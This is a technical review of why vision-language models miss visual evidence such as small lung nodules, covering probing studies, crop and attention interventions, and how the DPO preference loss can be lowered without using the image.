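- In a decision error, the vectors identify the content and the answer is still wrong.

"Adequate resolution" has to be checked separately. Koser, Kirscher and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?*, inserted artificial nodules into chest CTs and calculated how clearly they stood out after each model's preprocessing. Four of the seven models did not respond to any inserted nodule, even at 30 millimetres, although nodules of 8 millimetres or more were still clearly present in their input. Shrinking the scan therefore does not explain why the models missed nodules of those sizes. The cause could still be merging inside the model, or a failure to recognize the nodule or to use it.

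### Evidence that never reaches the answer

The model may not use the vectors at the nodule's position when it answers, even if they identify the nodule. Veikherman and colleagues tested whether they could make models use such evidence. They asked models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, and then increased the attention from the text tokens to the relevant object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which a probe had found the relevant evidence, and 12% of the others.

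These can reasonably be called search errors. Like a radiologist who never looks at a nodule on the film, the model has the information available but does not use it. Directing the model to the right place helps, as it does for a novice radiologist.

These are arguably decision errors because the model has already identified the visual content and only fails to use it, whereas a radiologist who never looked at the nodule still has to see and identify it. The repair also belongs in the language model, which preference training usually updates, rather than in the encoder, which it usually leaves frozen. About three quarters of the errors with detectable evidence also remained after pointing.

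The second argument is stronger when the question is what preference optimization can correct, so these misses count as decision errors from here on. "Unrouted evidence" means evidence that never reaches the answer. "Overruled evidence" reaches the answer but is outweighed, for example by a bias toward answering no.

This choice makes it easier to confirm that preference training mainly changes answer selection. If training teaches a model to use evidence it previously ignored, the gain counts as better selection, although a user might reasonably say the model has started to see the nodule. Experiments that can distinguish unrouted from overruled evidence should therefore report the two separately.

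### Five tests on one missed nodule

Suppose a chest X-ray is 1,024 pixels wide and contains a nodule in a box 45 pixels across, which covers about 0.19% of the image. That is the median size in a collection used in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026). At MedGemma's input size, the box is 39 pixels across and fills about half the area that one image token represents. The model is asked whether there is a nodule and answers no.

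**Crop.** A researcher cuts the nodule out of the full-resolution file with some margin, enlarges it and shows it next to the whole film. If the answer changes to yes, lost detail is a likely cause. But a crop also hints that something is there, so the model should answer no when shown an equally enlarged piece of normal lung. A circle drawn around the nodule on the original film is another control, because it shows where the nodule is without adding detail.

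The researcher trains a **probe**, a small classifier that tells nodules from normal lung using the model's vectors, and applies it to this film. The result depends on which vectors the probe reads. Muthyala and colleagues put tiny artificial marks on X-rays and tested five encoders. Probes that read one summary vector for the whole image performed close to chance, while probes that read the patches at the mark were almost perfect. A probe that reads the wrong vectors can therefore make a decision error look like a recognition error. Later layers need probing too, since the language model may have strengthened a weak signal. Even then, a failed probe may mean only that this probe could not extract the information, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cautions.

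**Forced choice.** The model sees two films and has to say which one contains the nodule, so a general reluctance to say yes no longer matters. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) shows how large such leanings can be. Claude Opus 4.8 recognized 96.2% of AI-generated portraits but also called 68.2% of real photographs AI-generated, which averages out at 64% correct. Sensitivity, written $d'$, separates ability from leaning:

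$$d' = z(0.962) - z(0.682) \approx 1.30$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and $\Phi$ is its inverse. If the evidence for both kinds of image is normally distributed with equal spread, the same model would have a probability of $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, or about 82%, of picking the AI-generated portrait from a pair.

The result also depends on which scans are compared. Koser and colleagues compared scores for "yes" on scans with and without an inserted 20-millimetre nodule. MedGemma 1.5 scored 94% of scans higher with the nodule than without it. When the two scans came from different patients, the one with the nodule scored higher only 72% of the time. The nodule raised the score by an average of 0.81 standard deviations, which was small compared with the ordinary variation between patients. Pairs from the same patient show whether the model responds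 to the nodule at all, while pairs from different patients show whether that response is strong enough to be useful. Lowering the threshold for "yes" would catch more of these nodules but cause more false alarms.

**Blank image.** Replacing the X-ray with a blank shows what the model answers by default. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three multimodal models that normally used the X-ray then answered "no" for every finding, unless they declined to answer. A "no" on a blank is therefore consistent with all three errors. Comparing the probability of "yes" on the X-ray and on the blank is more informative, though the result depends on which blank is used. Qwen3-VL-32B never answered "yes" when given noise, but it answered "yes" to 30.5% of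 the questions when given no image.

A blank image also removes the rest of the chest. Koser and colleagues instead replaced only the nodules in real scans with normal lung from the same scan. CT-CHAT separated patients with nodules from those without with an AUC of 0.71 both before and after the change, so it must have relied on something other than the nodules they removed. (The AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one.) For NV-Reason-CT, the AUC on one collection fell from 0.88 to 0.60, which means much of its success depended on the nodules.

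**True description.** The researcher replaces the film with an accurate written description. *See, Think, Use* (2026) and *Lost in Perception* (2026) do this with both human-written and model-written descriptions to separate perception from reasoning. For the nodule, the text should describe a round, well-defined white spot one centimetre wide in the lung, without using the word "nodule". A model that has learned what a nodule looks like should then answer yes when asked whether there is one.

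If the model answers no, but answers yes once the text contains the word, it probably lacks medical knowledge. This problem is separate from all three errors, and *MMErroR* (2026) likewise separates knowledge errors from visual perception errors. Without this test, missing knowledge can be mistaken for a decision error, because a probe learns from its training labels which spots are nodules and so may succeed on the vectors of a model that has never learned the concept.

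The table shows what each problem predicts for the missed nodule.

| Test | Search error | Recognition error | Decision error | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged crop next to the full film | Yes | No | Usually no; may become yes if the evidence was unrouted | No |
| Probe at the nodule on the full film | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | May succeed |
| Forced choice between the same film with and without the nodule | Chance | Chance | Correct if overruled, chance if unrouted | Unclear |
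| Probability of "yes", film against blank | Nodule adds nothing | Nodule adds nothing | Nodule raises it if overruled | Unclear |
| True description of the spot | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | No |

The description test should come first, to rule out missing knowledge. If the probe then succeeds, the miss is a decision error. If the probe fails, the crop distinguishes search errors from recognition errors.

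### How much cropping repairs

Zhang and colleagues grouped questions about text in photographs by how much of the image the answer filled. They then gave the model an enlarged copy of the area containing the answer, along with the original image. For answers that filled less than 0.5% of the image, this raised accuracy from 39.4% to 70.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 65.8% to 75.6% for GPT-4o. For answers that filled 5% or more, the gains were only 6.3 and 2.6 percentage points.

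A crop points to the answer whatever the answer's size, so the much larger gains on small text suggest that lost detail was the main problem. When Veikherman and colleagues pointed to the relevant object only by blurring everything around it, the error rate of LLaVA-1.6 fell just from 39.2% to 36.6%, although their questions were about objects, not small text.

Some failures that remain after cropping come from ambiguous labels rather than recognition or decision errors. In *LOCI* (2026), most of the remaining failures were of this kind. In one case, the model answered that a handbag was pale pink, but the answer key listed it as white.

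Medical images seem to be a counterexample. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) cropped scans to boxes drawn by human annotators. They tested four commercial models on 589 questions about anatomy and abnormalities. On the questions with short answers, cropping lowered every model's accuracy, by 0.9 points (GPT-5.1) to 18.0 points (GPT-5.5). Chen and colleagues conclude that perception is not a bottleneck that better localization would remove.

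The experiment does not support a claim that strong. The crop replaced the full image, so the model could not see the surrounding anatomy. The boxes also enclosed whole organs, which usually remain visible when the image is shrunk. Radiologists who viewed chest films in separate pieces had similar trouble. The result is a good reason to show the crop next to the full film, but it is weak evidence on whether shrinking the image hides small nodules.

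Even adding a crop can make a correct answer wrong. Shen and colleagues describe a model that correctly answered that a road sign prohibited speeding. When given an enlarged crop with the words "slow down", it answered that slowing down was prohibited. Crop experiments should therefore count the answers that crops make wrong as well as those they correct.

### Models that zoom

Some models can request crops of an image while they work, so search is a real stage for them. The log of requested regions is the closest equivalent to an eye-tracking record. If no crop contains the nodule, the model has made almost the same kind of search error a human reader makes. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) describes failures in which the model requested the wrong region and others in which it had the right crop and still answered wrongly.

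Zooming helps only if the model can locate the area to zoom in on. Chen and colleagues asked models to draw boxes around structures in medical images. GPT-5.5 did better than most, but fewer than one in five of its boxes overlapped the correct one by at least half. Every model failed on a small lung cancer. The method of Shen and colleagues is also limited for screening because it zooms only when the model's confidence in its answer is low, so it does not zoom in on a nodule that the model misses with high confidence.

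In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash models tools for cropping, drawing lines and sampling colours, and tested them on visual illusions. To check whether a line was straight, the models usually drew a straight reference line in the right place, but then often called the target line straight although it visibly curved away from the reference. This looks like a decision error, but the models may have located the line without detecting the curve. The colour questions give stronger evidence of a decision error. When the tool returned two slightly different colour codes, the model noted the difference and still concluded that the colours were effectively the same. The evidence was already in its context as text, so a sharper image would not have helped.

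## Probing studies of evidence that models encode but do not use

A mistake counts as a decision error only if the model's vectors encode what is in the image, which researchers mostly check with probes. If most mistakes are decision errors, preference training could correct many of them even with the vision encoder frozen.

### How a probe works

To build a probe for nodules, a researcher runs a few hundred labelled X-rays through the model without changing its parameters and saves the vectors from one layer. The simplest probe computes

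$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

where $h$ is the saved vector, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1, as in the DPO loss. Training adjusts only $w$ and $c$, so that $\hat{p}$ comes out high for X-rays with a nodule and low for the others. The researcher then tries the probe on X-rays it has not seen. If it does well, the vectors contain information about nodules in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

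Because the probe can compute only a weighted sum, its success means the model must already have done most of the processing needed to extract the information. A large network could learn to detect the nodule directly from the X-ray's pixels, so its success would not show that the model had identified the nodule. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) used probes to estimate the slant and curvature of textured surfaces from the vision modules of four models. On one model's raw patch vectors, before any layer had processed them, the probes explained at most 3% of the variation in slant and were close to chance on curvature. Probes on later layers recovered the geometry, although the models' answers did not reflect it.

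A probe can still succeed for the wrong reason. A vector may have more than 1,000 entries, and with 200 training images a weighted sum can fit almost any set of labels. Researchers therefore retrain the probe on shuffled labels to see what score it reaches when there is nothing to learn. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* did this 1,000 times for each probe. But shuffling does not show whether a probe relies on a misleading cue. If most of the X-rays with nodules came from one hospital, a probe could learn to recognize that hospital's scanner instead of the nodules. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that probes can overstate how far a model relies on the image unless researchers also remove the image and test again.

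Even a sound probe shows only that information is available. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the model's vectors or attention and checking whether its answer changes. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, tests availability and use separately in this way.

### Circles and lines in 2024

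*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024), an early and widely noticed study, tested four leading models of the time on seven very simple tasks, such as deciding whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. The models averaged 58% correct, compared with 24% for guessing. The team then trained probes on the vision encoders of two small open models, and these probes were at least 99.47% accurate on the circle and crossing-line tasks. The team attributed the errors to the language model's failure to turn the encoder's information into words.

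The result shows that the encoder can preserve fine spatial detail. It is weaker evidence about why the four leading models failed, because the team could not probe those closed models. A program also generated all the images from the same few templates, so a probe could learn a measurement that works only on such drawings. Two tasks with drawn shapes also cannot show what share of errors on ordinary photographs has the same cause.

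### Estimating the share of errors with encoded evidence

Veikherman and colleagues set out to measure that share. The quantity they estimate is

$$\mu = P(\text{the vectors contain the needed evidence} \mid \text{the answer is wrong})$$

The study used 6,074 photographs of cluttered scenes, averaging more than 17 objects each. Each question was about the colour, material or shape of one object, and the prompt listed the possible answers (11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes). The two models were LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

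Their probe, VELens, takes an indirect route. Suppose the question is about the colour of a yellow car.

1. The probe takes the vectors of the image tokens inside a box around the car, at every layer of the language model.
2. It passes each vector through the model's output step, which normally scores every word in the vocabulary as a possible next word. This technique is known as the logit lens.
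3. It computes what fraction of the other colour words rank below "yellow", and averages this over the car's tokens. The result is one number per layer.
4. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a yes or no on whether the car is yellow.

A companion probe checks whether the model has located the car. An error counts as one with encoded evidence only if both probes return a positive result.

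This design partly answers the objection that a probe may learn the task itself. The regression has one weight per layer, 28 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while an ordinary probe has thousands. The ranking of the colour words comes from the model. VELens also worked on colours, materials and shapes left out of its training. Its best version separated attributes that an object had from those it lacked with an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

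By this measure, LLaVA had the evidence in 84.4% of its errors and Qwen in 70.0%.

#### The bounds

Both figures depend on how often the probe detects evidence that is not there. Let $d$ be the share of errors in which the probe detects evidence, and $f$ its false alarm rate on errors where the evidence is missing. Even if the probe never overlooks real evidence, the true share is at least

$$\mu \ge \frac{d - f}{1 - f}$$

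Nobody can measure $f$ directly, since nobody knows which errors lack evidence. The team instead covered the object in each photograph with moderate noise and used the detection rate on these images as a proxy for $f$. Their lower bounds, 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, imply detection rates of about 31% and 23%.

These false alarm rates may be too high, because people can still recognize the object through the noise, so some of the detections must reflect real evidence. This makes the lower bounds cautious. But the rates may also be too low, because the objects a model gets wrong may be ambiguous in a way that noise does not imitate. For a greyish-blue coat, "gray" and "blue" could both rank high. If the true false alarm rate were 50%, the lower bounds would fall to 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen, so only LLaVA's would still be a majority.

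To estimate an upper bound, the team made the object more visible by blurring everything around it. Detection among LLaVA's errors rose only from 86.5% to 88.8%. This puts the upper bound at 95% or higher, which rules out very little. The noise test was more informative. Detection fell to 10.4% when noise almost completely replaced the object, so the probe relied mostly on the object rather than the background.

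#### What the estimate may include by mistake

Some answers marked wrong may be right. To get a short list of options, the team merged the detailed labels in the dataset, so that "off white" became gray and "octagonal" became triangular. A model that calls an off-white jacket white therefore gets the question wrong. If its vectors also rank "gray" high, the miss counts as unused evidence, even though white was a reasonable answer. LLaVA missed 39.2% of these fairly easy questions, and merged labels like these probably account for some of the misses.

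The probe also has two advantages over the model. The researchers give it the object's location, and it scores one colour at a time, so it can detect evidence for the right colour without ranking that colour above the wrong one the model chose.

The attention experiment tests whether the encoded evidence can change the answer. Stronger attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others. Most of the 12% may be due to chance, since a model that gives up a wrong colour and picks another at random will be right one time in ten. If so, the encoded evidence accounts for about 13 of the 25 percentage points. The intervention was crude. It multiplied the attention weight of the object's tokens by about seven in every layer before rescaling, and it turned nearly 5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. A better method might correct more errors,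 but this experiment directly supports a much smaller share than 84% or 70%.

### Encoders that outperform the full model

A rougher measure, which researchers have applied to more kinds of task, compares the accuracy of a probe on the encoder with the accuracy of the model's answers. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on six tasks, such as judging depth or finding which of four points in one image matches a marked point in another. A direct readout of the encoder's vectors did well, but the full models did much worse, often close to chance, and their choices resembled those of models that had no image.

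Fu and colleagues then tested three explanations. They first tested whether visual information fades on its way through the language model, and found that probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder. They next tested whether the wording of the prompt was at fault, and found that adding up to ten trained vectors to the prompt helped only a little. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, and fine-tuning the language model helped most.

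That last result is encouraging for preference training, which usually updates the language model. It does not prove that the language model only began to use information that was already there, because the model may instead have learned to identify depth or matching points from the image tokens. The finding that information stays readable throughout may also not hold for every task. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about the outlines of objects builds up over the first two thirds of the layers and then drops steeply.

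In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) placed probes after the encoder and after the projector and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the written answers. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent correct.

| Task | Probe after encoder | Probe after projector | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0 | 97.5 | 93.6 |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 27.3 |
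| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |

Many of the misses behind the 65-point gap for breeds and species may be cases of missing knowledge rather than decision errors. The probe learned the breed names from labelled photographs, but only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA were about dog breeds, so the model may never have learned which vectors go with "Norfolk terrier". The shuffled-label control used by Chandhok and colleagues cannot rule this out, because the probe learned from correct labels. Training can close such a gap, but only by teaching the model something new.

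The order reverses for spatial arrangement, where the written answers were right 63% of the time and the probes only about half the time. Guessing would give 25%. The team concluded that the encoder captures arrangement poorly. That may be true, but the language model gets its visual information only from the image tokens, so the tokens must have contained more than the probes extracted. The probes read the average of the patch vectors, which loses much of the information about where things are.

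*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) offers better evidence that encoders lose some information. It selected 83 images for which a model's output hardly changed when the image was altered, and trained probes on the encoders of six models to tell the original images from the altered ones. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.91 on images of the same type where the output did change, but lower on the selected images. Part of the failure therefore seems to lie in the encoding, and training only the language model would not correct that part.

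### Attention to the right place before a wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines attention instead of training probes. In images where people had marked the area containing the answer, the deeper layers of several models gave tokens in that area much more attention than other image tokens, even when the answer was wrong. The paper concludes that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

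Attention alone cannot establish that a model has encoded the evidence in an image. Zhang and colleagues found that models also attend to the right place when the text there is too small for them to read.

Liu and colleagues found stronger support by altering the image. They selected the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked areas, averaged those layers' attention for each image patch, and darkened the patches that received little attention. The model then answered again from the darkened image. Across eight models and four sets of questions, exact matches with the correct answer rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Instructing the models to attend to the visual evidence made almost no difference. Darkening adds no detail to the image, so lost detail cannot fully explain the errors it corrected.

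The improvement could, however, reflect better recognition, because the darkened image goes through the encoder again. Each patch's vector depends on its surroundings, so a darker background may have made the vectors themselves clearer. Memory problems also prevented the team from extracting attention from half of the models, so it used Qwen2.5-VL's attention for these. They include LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which had the largest gain, from 38.5% to 49.6%. That gain shows that highlighting the right place helps, but not that LLaVA-NeXT was already attending to it. The four models that used attention from their own family gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

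All four sets of questions involve reading text in photographs, documents, receipts or infographics. A word on a receipt is easy to identify once the model attends to it, but a nodule often is not.

### Correct answers that disappear in later layers

In some errors, the model seems to encode the right answer but give a wrong one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures of familiar things with an unusual count, such as an animal with an extra leg. A probe at each layer estimated the count from the vector of the last prompt token, where the model begins its answer. The analysis included only layers whose probes were more than 90% accurate on new images. Among wrong answers that gave the familiar count, the probe assigned the true count a probability of over 50% at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 62.5%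 for one with 7 billion.

The vector is at the answering position, so the count had already reached that position from the image tokens. These errors are therefore good candidates for overruled evidence, whereas the attention experiment by Veikherman and colleagues mainly addresses unrouted evidence. The study selected answers that followed expectation, so the percentages are not shares of all errors.

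Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, describe a similar case. In the picture, a short slanted line on the left points exactly at the top one of 11 dots on the right. Of 131 people, only six chose the top dot, and the average choice was between the fourth and fifth dots. Five models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, erred in the same direction. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a probe trained on 68 drawings predicted the correct dot from the encoder's vectors with an average error of 0.71 dots. The model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and by 5.6 when it counted from the bottom.

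The team then applied the logit lens to each of the language model's 64 layers. The digit 1, the correct answer, rose to a probability of 0.4 to 0.5 in the middle layers, and 5 replaced it in the late ones. This is less convincing than the probe result because the experiment used a single picture and 1 might be the digit the model starts from. The digit also rose in the middle layers when the answer began with "The topmost dot is the", a sentence the model can complete without judging the line. A picture in which the line points at the seventh dot would help to test this explanation, and Watanabe and colleagues recommend using a target in the middle of the column.

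Naming the illusion did not help the model, nor did telling it to ignore prior knowledge. Preference training could in principle change the late layers directly, but fewer than one in twenty people chose the correct dot, so pairs labelled by eye would probably reinforce the error.

A change of rules can cause errors even when the picture stays the same. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) gave 14 models pictures of finished board games and asked who had won, either under the usual rules or under reversed rules in which, for example, three in a row loses. Average accuracy fell from 67.1% under the usual rules to 52.5% under the reversed ones. The boards were identical, so perception cannot explain the difference. When made-up words replaced "winner" and "loser", accuracy under the reversed rules rose to 63.1%. Adjusting the vectors in late layers also recovered some of the lost accuracy.

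Other illusions suggest that the cause differs between models. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) altered classic illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 4.5%, which looks like recall overriding perception. But when the team made the same changes to images without the illusion pattern, accuracy still fell from 96.6% to 52.2%, so GPT-5 evidently had trouble seeing some of the changes too. In the Qwen models, the illusion pattern did not make the drop any larger, and Sun and colleagues suspect a limit in visual processing. Most of their evidence comes from the models' answers, but it is a reason not to assume that the share of unused evidence in one model holds for another.

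### From colours to subtle findings

Colour, material and ordinary shapes are among the easiest things to read from an image, and vision encoders are trained on many captions that mention them. The high shares that Veikherman and colleagues report may therefore not hold for a faint nodule.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond easy attributes. *CueClash* (2026) asked models to draw a map of a scene from a picture. In two Qwen3-VL models, probes recovered far more about the scene's depth than the drawn maps showed. Muthyala and colleagues likewise found that patch vectors preserve tiny artificial marks on X-rays almost perfectly.

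But VELens can detect only evidence for which the vocabulary has a word. That is a significant limit, because models seem to compare things much better when those things have names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports this gap even where probes find enough information for both named and unnamed things. Teaching the models invented names for new shapes closed much of the gap. Many subtle findings in radiology have no everyday name, and a slight difference in outline may be all that distinguishes a nodule from a vessel seen end-on.

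Evidence can also be encoded more or less strongly. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* found that the directions representing different concepts in a model's vectors overlap, and that the amount of overlap correlates strongly with the model's errors. A faint nodule, for example, might shift the vectors only slightly towards "nodule". A probe trained on hundreds of X-rays could detect that shift, but the shift might be too weak for the model to answer yes without also raising false alarms. Calling such evidence unused would overstate how much the model could gain from using it better. Koser and colleagues inserted nodules that some CT models did not respond to, and without probes, nobody can tell whether those models encoded any evidence of those nodules.

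### How many errors this leaves open to training

For simple questions about colour, material and shape, training that changes only how a model uses its evidence could in principle correct 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 78% and 61%. LLaVA's error rate on these questions would then fall from 39% to between 6% and 9%. This assumes that the training makes the model use all the encoded evidence and breaks no correct answers. In practice, researchers have corrected about a quarter of the errors by redirecting attention.

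When a model miscounts by giving the expected number, the evidence for the correct count is available in roughly 50 to 60% of cases. There is no reliable estimate for spatial arrangement errors or missed nodules.

All the shares come from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the strongest current models. None of these studies tests preference training, so the shares indicate how much it could correct, but they don't show how much it actually corrects.

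## Why a preference loss can be lowered without using the image

If a model's vectors contain the right evidence, preference training could teach the model to use it, but the DPO loss can fall without this. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and a model can achieve that by learning which kinds of answers are usually preferred, without using the image.

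### The gradient of the DPO loss

The gradient of a loss shows how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. For one pair, the DPO loss depends on a single number, the margin $m$:

$$m = \beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,], \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only $\pi_\theta$ contributes to the gradient of each shift $s$. The chain rule then gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues report:

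$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, v) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, v)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair. In the nodule example, it fell from 0.50 at the start to 0.44 when the probability of "Yes" reached 0.60, and to 0.40 when it reached 0.90. The bracket raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. The image $v$ appears only as an input to these two probabilities, and no term measures how much it contributed to them.

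### Two ways to widen the margin

The log-probability of any answer splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, v) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, v)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The first part is the log-probability of the answer given the question without the image. The second part, known as pointwise mutual information, is the amount the image adds to that log-probability. It is positive if the image makes the answer more probable and zero if the image makes no difference.

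Let $a(y)$ be the change in the first part since training began and $b(y)$ the change in the second, so that $s(y) = a(y) + b(y)$. The margin becomes

$$m = \beta\,[\,a(y_w) - a(y_l)\,] + \beta\,[\,b(y_w) - b(y_l)\,]$$

The loss depends only on the sum. In the nodule example, a model that learns to detect the nodule lowers its loss through $b$, and one that learns to say yes to every chest X-ray lowers it just as far through $a$.

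*Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park et al., 2026) derives a similar split for captions supplied with an image, and concludes that the loss can fall to zero without the caption contributing anything. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) similarly uses Bayes' rule to split the log-odds that a model mentions an object into the sum of the visual evidence for the object and a language prior, which is how strongly the text alone suggests it. Preference training can improve either term.

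In practice, most of the reduction in loss can come from the question-only part. Chen and Li found that preferred answers gained more log-probability without the image than with it. This means that $b(y_w)$ was negative for those answers, so the image supported them less after training than before.

### The log 2 example

Whether a model can lower the preference loss without using the image depends on the training pairs. Suppose every pair asks "Is there a dog in the picture?" and offers the answers "Yes" and "No". Suppose also that training is image-blind, meaning that it shifts each answer's log-probability by the same amount for every picture. Training then favours "No" by a single margin $d$ across the whole data set.

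If no picture contains a dog, "No" always wins and the average loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$. It approaches zero as $d$ grows, so the model can satisfy the data perfectly by always denying dogs. If half the pictures contain a dog, the labels swap equally often and the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)\big] = \tfrac12 \log\big(2 + e^{d} + e^{-d}\big) \ge \log 2$$

The minimum is at $d = 0$, where nothing has changed since training began.

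| Margin $d$ in favour of "No" | Average loss if "No" always wins | Average loss if each answer wins half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.724 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 1.127 |

When the labels are balanced, the loss can fall below $\log 2$, or 0.693, only if training changes the model's answers differently for different images. When they are only partly balanced, the loss can fall below that level without using the image. For example, if "No" is the preferred answer in 80% of pairs, shifting the model toward "No" equally for every image can lower the loss to 0.500.

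Even perfectly balanced labels guarantee only that the model must use something in the image to get its loss below $\log 2$, and that may not be the dog. If most of the dogs are on lawns, a model that detects grass will also get below $\log 2$.

### Cues in the text of real pairs

Most preference data consists of long answers, each written for one image, so the same two answers hardly ever appear with their labels swapped. A model can therefore lower the loss without using the image by learning any pattern in the wording that predicts the label, just as it could by learning that "No" always wins.

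*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a cue in VLFeedback, a large collection of answer pairs labelled by language models. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be", as the rejected ones, and a model can learn to hedge without looking at any image. After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before.

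Hedging might just accompany more careful answers, so the team also tested the judges directly. They added hedges and phrases such as "Based on the visual information in the image" to 96 of LLaVA's answers to MMHal-Bench, a hallucination benchmark scored from zero to six. The claims stayed the same, but the average scores from three judge models rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points. The effect was small but consistent, and training on thousands of pairs can amplify it.

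Liang and colleagues address this by labeling the pairs differently. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's vectors as a small number of active features, and reserve some features for concepts that both images and text can activate. They score each answer by the fraction of its active shared features that the image also activates, and label the higher-scoring answer as preferred. DPO on these labels reduced hallucination more than DPO on the judges' labels, for three models and on three benchmarks. The score may be less suitable for questions about absence, because a correct answer such as "There is no dog" could activate a dog feature that the image does not, which would lower the answer's score.

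### Images with identical vectors

Better pairs cannot help if the language model receives the same vectors for two images. Suppose a frozen encoder and projector $E$ turn an X-ray with a nodule, $v_1$, and one without, $v_2$, into identical image tokens. Then

$$E(v_1) = E(v_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_\theta(y \mid x, v_1) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x, v_2) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the parameters of the language model. A radiologist may label both X-rays correctly, but the two pairs then pull the same probabilities in opposite directions. At the start of training their gradients cancel exactly, and the average loss over the two cannot fall below $\log 2$.

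Identical vectors are an extreme case. If the vectors differ slightly, the language model can learn to amplify the difference. But it will also respond more strongly to unrelated differences of the same kind, so false alarms may rise along with correct detections.

The limit applies to much of the research on better preference losses. For example, Liang and colleagues froze the encoder and projector, and Ko and colleagues trained only layers of the language model. Training the encoder too (a later section covers the evidence) removes the limit only when the two images still differ after resizing. They no longer differ if resizing has erased the nodule.

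### Answers the model almost never gives

DPO also depends on how likely each answer already is under the reference model. The best model under its objective multiplies that probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* that an answer the reference model almost never produces will stay rare.

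An answer's final probability depends heavily on its starting probability. Suppose one answer has a reward 1 higher than all the others, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Its odds then grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This raises a starting probability of 1% to above 99%, but raises one in a billion to only about one in 45,000.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *P²-DPO* that answers the reference model almost never gives are mathematically impossible to learn, and that the weight of the pair vanishes as the reference probability of the better answer approaches zero. This does not follow. At the start of training, the trained model is identical to the reference model, so the margin is zero and the weight is 0.5, however rare the answer is. The DPO loss also puts no ceiling on the reward, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The limit is practical, since a short training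 run that stays near the reference model will do little to make very rare answers likely.

The limit is stricter when developers sample both answers from the model itself. Yu and colleagues draw five answers per question, and a trained classifier marks each as hallucinated or not. If all five are hallucinated or none is, the question yields no clean pair and they drop it. Keeping these questions would have nearly doubled the training set, so the model could learn nothing from almost half of the questions.

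If each sample is correct with probability $p$, the chance of getting a usable pair from five samples is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

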